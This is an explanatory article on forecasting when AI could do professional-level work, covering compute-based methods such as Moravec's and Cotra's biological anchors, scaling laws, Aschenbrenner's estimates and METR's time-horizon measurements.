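# Forecasting when AI could do professional work across a whole field from trends in compute and capability

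## What a trend-based forecast of professional-level AI consists of

A trend-based forecast of AI extends the curve of a quantity that has grown steadily for years to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. For professional-level AI, that level represents the ability to do the work of trained people across a whole field, such as software engineering or farming.

Trend-based forecasts of AI predate today's systems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computer speed with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted human-level machines in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts this history and also forecasts from trends, but it tracks what AI systems can do instead of comparing computers with the brain.

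### Quantities, doublings and milestones

Forecasters mostly extend trends in either training compute or benchmark scores. Training compute is an input: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For leading models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what the finished model can do.

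Benchmarks soon become so easy that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a better one, which researchers call saturation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at around 90%. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* concludes that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later systems, because tests hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet. One way around this is to place models that took different tests on a common scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does before extending the resulting capability score to 2028. Another is to measure a model's time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) does. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans,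 that a model completes in half of its attempts.

The growth that forecasters extend is usually exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, and one that grows sixfold a year doubles about every four and a half months. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which forecasters can extend with a ruler.

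A straight trend line can mislead. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A doubled score does not show that the underlying ability doubled. The objection does not apply to training compute, since every operation counts the same, but compute is only one input to capability.

The milestone is the defined level of ability or automation whose date the forecaster wants to predict. One example is the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project to build general AI. Forecasters usually give a median, the date they think is as likely to prove too early as too late, and often an 80% interval around it. The interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone comes before it and a 10% chance that it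 comes after it or never. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median for the full automation of coding at mid-2032, with an interval from mid-2027 to 2085. The lower end is five years before the median, and the upper end is more than fifty years after it. Intervals in this field are often lopsided in this way because a future milestone can't come earlier than the present but could come arbitrarily late.

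### Why forecasters turn to trends

No theory of machine learning predicts when, or at what model size, a given ability will appear. The nearest thing is scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add compute and data. Researchers can use a scaling law to argue that a model with ten times the compute will predict text better, but not to determine whether it could run a software project for a month. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about trend-based forecasting as a whole, noting that the link between what researchers can measure and general intelligence is unclear.

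Extending a trend is a way of forecasting without that theory. One argument for it is its record. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has historically done better than intuition alone, and Sarma and colleagues add that similar methods have worked reasonably well in related areas such as the growth of chip performance. A trend forecast also makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can dispute a particular number. The main argument against it is that it assumes the trend will continue, so a forecaster who relies on it will not foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

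There are alternatives:

- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities; a large one in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
- Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of many forecasters and score them for accuracy, on questions with strict rules for what counts as a yes.
- Base rates start from how often comparable things happened in the past, for instance how often a research field reached a long-standing goal within a given decade.

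In practice, forecasters mix methods. Lifland's model gave late 2030, but he used his judgement to move his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

### The five steps and the formula

Whatever the quantity, a trend-based forecast goes through five steps.

1. Choose a quantity that has been rising and that has some connection with the work in question.
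2. Fit its growth, which usually means finding the doubling time that best matches past values.
3. Choose the level of the quantity that stands for professional work.
4. Assume how the growth continues: at the same pace, slower or faster.
5. State a date, with a range around it.

When the pace stays constant, the arithmetic is short. A quantity that stands at P today and doubles every D months will stand at P × 2^(t/D) after t months. Set that equal to the required level L, solve for t, and the result is t = D × log₂(L ÷ P). In words:

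date = start + doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings between the present level and the required one.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that in January 2030 the best AI system can finish software tasks that take a person 5 hours, and that this length doubles every 6 months. The forecaster decides that a 320-hour project, about two months of full-time work, counts as professional-level work. Going from 5 hours to 320 is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. At 6 months each, these take 36 months, so the forecast date is January 2033.

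The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the required level, because an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling, while an error in the level only adds or removes a few. If the required level is 640 hours instead of 320, the date slips by one doubling, to July 2033. If the doubling time is 12 months instead of six, the whole wait doubles and the date becomes January 2036. A forecaster can therefore be quite vague about the level and still name a date, provided the level is uncertain by a factor of two or four and not a thousand.

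The forecaster gets a range of dates by varying the inputs. If the required level is between 160 and 1,280 hours and the doubling time is between 4 and 8 months, the dates run from September 2031 to May 2035. This range has no probability attached. To get an 80% interval, the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible input values, has a computer draw many combinations, and cuts off the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the resulting dates.

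The formula needs changing if the doubling time changes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a pattern known as superexponential growth, the six doublings in the example take about 28 months instead of 36. If each takes 10% more time than the one before, they take about 46 months.

### How each step can fail

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records but found the records inadequate. Costa assembled data on 62 AI systems to connect training compute with capability. Compute estimates existed for 43 of them and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Developers of closed models, the ones with measured horizons, mostly do not publish their compute, and no closed model from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. A forecaster who wants to predict capability from compute therefore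 has only seven data points, and they cluster in time. The sample is one author's selection, not a complete list, and Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. But the finding shows that a quantity can rise smoothly for years and still be a poor basis for a forecast, because too few systems have public data on both that quantity and the capability it is meant to predict.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave three doubling times for the time horizon: about 135 days within 2025, 185 days in 2024, and 210 days over the longer history. For the six doublings in the invented example, the shortest figure gives a wait of 2.2 years and the longest almost 3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, compares recent growth of about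 tenfold a year with roughly threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who accepts the faster recent figure therefore still has to decide whether it will last.

The level that stands for professional work is often a guess, which is what the AI Futures Project calls the time horizon it chose for an Automated Coder. Such a guess can be badly wrong if it treats an hour of benchmark work as equivalent to an hour of real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents on their own internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would push the date back by two and a half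 years in the invented example. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case a one-off correction would be too small. The factor of 33 depends on an uncertain adjustment that Naam made to the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October, but that was up from 13% in March.

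A forecast also has to assume a future pace of progress, which may prove too fast or too slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizons as growing in proportion to compute, using OpenAI's projection of its own compute. In that model, AI reaches one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The delay depends on the assumption that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone.

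By contrast, evidence from November 2026 suggests that progress sped up at the AI developer Anthropic. The evaluation organisation METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's own index of test results, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. If the estimate is right, a forecaster who used the older doubling time would have underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of almost two, at least for this company and this kind of task.

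A forecaster can also handle the first four steps sensibly and still state too narrow a range. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Less than two months later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A new model released in February had reached about 12 hours, and her guess for December was now over 100 hours.

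Her upper figure of 40 hours corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months, and her revised guess to a doubling in under three months. That difference of a month or so makes the new guess two and a half times the top of her old range. The measurement of the new model was at least as uncertain as her forecast, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that contained her whole January range. She therefore based her verdict as much on what she had seen AI agents build as on the measurement.

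## Forecasting from training compute

The oldest way to forecast advanced AI from a trend is to estimate how much computation a capable system needs and then find the year when that much will be available. The speed and price of computers have followed fairly steady trends for decades, so a forecaster can usually say how much compute there is now and how fast the supply is growing. The amount a capable system needs is much harder to estimate because nobody has built one. Early forecasters based their estimates on the human brain.

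### Moravec and the speed of the brain

Moravec scaled up from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations researchers understood best, and estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. In 1988 he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. People usually remember this as a forecast of human-level AI in 2010, although some readers think he meant the whole span between the two dates.

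The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time, in 2008 according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and critic of such forecasts. Human-level AI did not arrive with it, and Moravec had already moved his date to 2040. His calculation left out learning. A machine as fast as a brain still needs training, and a brain that performs 10¹³ operations per second performs about 10²² by the age of 32. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took more than ten times as many operations to train and was still far from human level.

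Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same method and arrived at the late 2020s. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, that difference shifts the forecast by about 16 years. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless rates all three men's forecasts as surprisingly good compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. This rating compares their forecasts with other forecasts rather than with the outcome, because the late 2020s are not over.

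### Biological anchors

Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra asked what it would take to produce a brain, rather than to run one as Moravec had. Her milestone was "transformative AI", a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it.

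She estimated the requirement using six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from a 2022 guide to her report by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training the AI would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain developing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
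| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

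The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did about as much computation as a nematode worm. She set the lifetime anchor higher than the biological estimate, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones, and partly because the unadjusted figure implied that models from about 2020 already had a good chance of being transformative.

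The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they come from a product of three numbers:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

Cotra estimated the compute per second from the brain. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when predicting the next word but may take years when running a company. Cotra called this term her largest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the 100,000-fold difference between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

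When the anchors are ordered by size, their cumulative weight passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the report's central estimate of the compute required is roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra extended three trends to estimate when a developer could afford this. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

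Forecasters define effective compute as physical compute times the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the year before. Multiplying the yearly gains gives the yearly growth in effective compute. In Cotra's case the gains are about 1.3 for price, 1.4 for spending and 1.3 for algorithms, or roughly 2.5 combined.

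A simplified version of Cotra's calculation starts from the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that she expected $1 billion to buy in 2025. The central requirement is 75 million times as large. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in almost 20 years, by 2045. The full model's median is later because the trends eventually level off and half the weight is on larger requirements. It gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the quantities were still very much in flux.

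### Scaling laws in place of the brain

In *The Direct Approach* (2023) Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to do without the brain. They started from the scaling laws for prediction error. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they add up to about 0.25. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text requires a hundred times the compute. This roughly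 halves the sum of those two terms, to 0.12.

Barnett and Besiroglu converted this error into the amount of text an ideal judge, reading word by word, would need to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The smaller the removable error, the more text the judge needs. For Chinchilla, the judge would reach ten-to-one confidence after about nine tokens, and for a model with a hundred times the compute, after about 19. A model whose output stayed indistinguishable from human writing over the length of a scientific paper could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The compute for such a model would then be an upper limit on what automating science requires, since there may be a way that needs less compute.

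With Hoffmann's constants, a 10,000-token paper would need more than 10⁴³ FLOP, which is above even Cotra's evolution anchor. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore allowed for human judges being much less perceptive than an ideal one. If a person needs, say, 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, the requirement drops to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Nobody has measured that factor well for expert work. The requirement also depends heavily on the constants. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the exponents rose to 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the requirement for an ideal judge to less than 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

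The approach has become less useful for estimating a date. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a scaling law for predicting text does not describe the resulting gains. A model can also write working software without sounding like a human programmer. Both points are consistent with an upper limit, but they suggest that it may be far higher than the compute a given profession requires.

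### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive models. He judged that GPT-2, released in 2019, had the abilities of a preschooler and that GPT-4, released in 2023, had those of a bright high-school student. He estimated that compute had grown by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between them and that better algorithms had contributed the equivalent of another one to two, for a total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

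For the four years to the end of 2027 his sum ran as follows:

- Compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which makes two in four years, or three if companies build clusters costing over $100 billion.
- Algorithms also improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which makes two in four years, with a range of one to three.
- The total is three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about five.

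The trend rates alone give four orders of magnitude, so his best guess of five requires at least one of them to speed up. Five would be another jump of the same size. He argued that a similar jump from the level of a bright high-school student would plausibly produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and time to think, but did not include them in the five.

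His deadline has not passed, but part of his calculation can already be checked. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. His trend implied 16 times as much training compute by then, but the actual multiple was about 2.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate that *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) takes from a language model's summary. GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, used at least five times as much as GPT-4, which is also below the trend.

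Capability kept up with Aschenbrenner's forecast better than compute did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on its common scale. With unchanged methods, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, so the difference is equivalent to about 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner's total implied between 2.4 and 3 by that date. The match supports his forecast less than it appears to, because much of GPT-5's score comes from extra reasoning before it answers, which he would have counted as unhobbling rather than effective compute.

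The last step of his argument is the weakest. School years don't measure ability in equal steps, and nothing in the sum shows that the gap between a high-school student and an AI researcher is as large as the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take four to eight hours.

### Current growth in compute and algorithms

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses Epoch AI's finding that the physical compute for training leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. This growth comes from companies spending about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, hardware becoming 35% to 60% more cost-effective annually, and training runs getting longer. Most estimates of the growth rate are between 3.5 and 6 times a year, a narrow range for this field.

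Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a system from 2012. The best method of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency improved about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, which Crox also uses, is about 3 times a year.

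*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. Its researchers measured how much the capability score rises with compute alone in families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. They attributed the rest of the yearly improvement among leading models to better algorithms. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. They implied yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and, for the most recent family, twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

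The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude, given these rates and 4.5-fold growth in physical compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lower end | 4.5× | 7.7 years |
| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 5.9× | 6.5 years |
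| 1.7× | Hernandez and Brown | 7.7× | 5.7 years |
| 3× | Epoch AI's figure, as used by Crox | 13.5× | 4.4 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 27× | 3.5 years |
| 50× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, upper end | 225× | 2.1 years |

These methods also assume that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a very large one. The paper that gives the sixfold estimate suggests that this is false, but it had too little data to test it. If large runs benefit more, a rate measured on small or old models understates progress at the frontier, and Cotra's forecast understated it in roughly this way.

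### Which of Cotra's inputs proved wrong

Scott Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from scale and that companies would spend enormous sums on it. He says her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%.

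Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the AlexNet result and wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She then assumed a slower rate than the measured one, because she expected a transformative system to be harder to improve than an image classifier with a single well-defined score. Alexander reports that later research found the opposite, with slow measured progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and progress that can be ten times as fast on hard ones.

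The size of the total error depends on who does the comparison. Alexander estimates that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year against an expected 3.6-fold, while Crox estimates 12-fold against 2.5-fold. Crox's expected figure matches the product of Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. On Crox's figures, algorithms explain only about half of the shortfall. Physical compute explains the other half. Cotra expected it to grow a little under twofold a year once an initial burst of spending ended in 2025, but it has been growing four- to fivefold. She judged the burst itself well. Her estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025 is the right order of magnitude if GPT-4.5 took somewhat more than 10²⁶.

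In the simplified calculation, raising the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moves the date from 2045 to 2032, with the same requirement and starting point.

The report made this error despite giving a wide range of dates. Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement, and her distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes. But she entered the growth rates as single best guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out a couple of years after publication that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers typical.

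In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* kept her basic framework and added the effect of AI systems speeding up research. His model gave about 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy, and Crox's update of it gives about 2030. Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now generally centre on the 2030s. Several of these models build on Cotra's and use the same Epoch AI data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

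The 2050 median could still be right, because nobody has yet built transformative AI. Alexander judged it about twenty years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts. However, the growth rates used to calculate the median have proved wrong.

### Whether the brain constrains the date at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects to the approach as a whole rather than to any single input. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge needs. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed, but evolution's methods are nothing like an engineer's.

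Yudkowsky tests the reasoning by applying it to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he expects that they use computation just as differently. He says people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it.

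He also argued that the errors would not cancel out. Knowledge accumulates, so an estimate based on the method that needs the least compute today will tend to be too high. Researchers would look for a more efficient method instead of waiting until they could afford to run the known one. He also thought Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was far too slow when applied to the past, because it implied that 2017 methods predating the network design behind today's language models could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute.

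Cotra had already conceded part of this. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model was too pessimistic about later decades because researchers would probably have found other approaches by then. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, so the year it becomes affordable is a loose upper limit on the arrival date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, made this the main defence of the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

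The defence supports the later end of the forecast. If brute force will probably be affordable this century, then transformative AI is likely this century, which was a substantial claim in 2020. But the defence does not support the model's 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. An upper limit cannot rule out an early arrival, which was the possibility Yudkowsky raised.

Both sides cite progress since then as evidence for their view. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that no new paradigm has appeared and that the progress came from ordinary scaling, as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that models which reason at length before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they improved results without the usual increase in training compute. A commenter on that post counters that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person,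 which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

The disagreement is hard to settle because forecasters can count almost any new method, once it exists, as a gain in algorithmic efficiency and therefore in effective compute. The trend then looks smooth in hindsight, even when nobody could have predicted the method from the trend.

Alexander says that the extreme anchors cancel out when averaged and that removing them hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects that averaging helps only when each estimate is roughly right. Five inputs each wrong by a factor of two, it argues, give a combined error of less than a factor of five, but a single input with no connection to reality spoils the result. Its example is the evolution anchor, most of which is computation by nematodes. The choice of anchor also matters less when growth is faster. The short-horizon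 and long-horizon anchors are more than 12 years apart at Cotra's 2.5-fold growth, but less than five years apart at 12-fold growth.

### From compute to a named profession

Scaling laws relate training compute only to a model's prediction error, so even with a better estimate of future compute, a forecaster would still not have a date for when AI could do any particular kind of work.

Davidson's model comes closest to filling that gap, because it links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. In his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another four. He based this on several considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. To place current systems on this curve, Crox guessed that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and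 development, a figure he admits is hard to ground empirically. That guess alone lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² and brings the date forward from 2040 to 2032. Updating only the growth of compute and algorithms, using data, brings it forward to late 2034, so the input with the least evidence has the larger effect.

The 2.5% guess is also about AI research, while the forecast covers the whole economy. Even if the guess were right, it would not show how much of a farmer's or a surgeon's work the same models could do.

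In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's expected score on a test depends on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. With enough results to estimate both, a forecaster can convert extra compute into an expected score. But while all models still score close to zero on a test, the estimate of its difficulty is very uncertain and probably too high. The method can't be used for a profession that has no test.

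A single capability score also hides differences between fields. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a set of programming problems than their overall scores predict and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. So two developers could reach the same effective compute and overall score, but only one might have a model useful to a software company.

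The scale's developers acknowledge that they cannot say which tasks a system could do if it were ahead of today's by twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. To give the scores a practical meaning, they compared the scores with METR's time horizons for the same models. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so it can be roughly converted into a length of working time, mostly for software tasks.

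## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters now start from METR's time horizons because working time is easier to compare with a job than compute is. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster who expects this trend to continue can calculate when models will complete tasks that take a person a week, a month or a year.

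### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and for the models of 2025, which could write complex programs. No benchmark covered that range. They therefore combined three sets of tasks and ordered them all by how long they take a skilled person, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The original collection had 170 tasks:

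- 66 single steps from a software developer's day, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds (the SWAA set);
- 97 software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours (from a larger set called HCAST);
- seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours (RE-Bench).

METR paid engineers to attempt the tasks. An attempt failed if the engineer gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow engineer than an ordinary average does. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

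METR then gave the tasks to twelve models, with no time limit and a generous limit on how much text they could produce. Each model attempts a task several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from 100% to 0%, describes how the chance of success drops as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

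Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. METR picks the H and β that best fit each model's successes and failures. When t equals H, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 80% for a shorter task, of length H × 2^(−1.39 ÷ β).

The two points can be far apart. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These figures imply a β of about 0.4. On that curve, the model completes 96% of one-minute tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. Near the middle of the curve, doubling task length lowers the chance of success by only about ten percentage points, so an error of five points in the measured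 success rate changes the horizon by about 40%.

A five-hour horizon describes an average over one collection of tasks, nearly all of them in software. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in five hours, and it may finish a task in minutes rather than working for five hours.

### The series from 2019 to November 2026

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models, with confidence intervals in brackets. The last column uses Time Horizon 1.1, the revised set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

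| Model | Release | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
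| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5–66) |

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept its old estimates for models before 2023. The estimate for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

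The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR also changed its testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. It concluded that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Forecasters using the post-2023 trend should therefore allow for an error of perhaps a fifth in the doubling time from the choice of tasks alone.

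In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January estimates in the table predate the correction. A 20% reduction delays a forecast by a little over two months if horizons double every seven months, and by one month at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached roughly 16 hours in METR's tests that spring. METR cautioned that measurements at that length were noisy, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes. The original tasks had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, and METR had already written in its *February 2026 progress report* that it needed new tasks.

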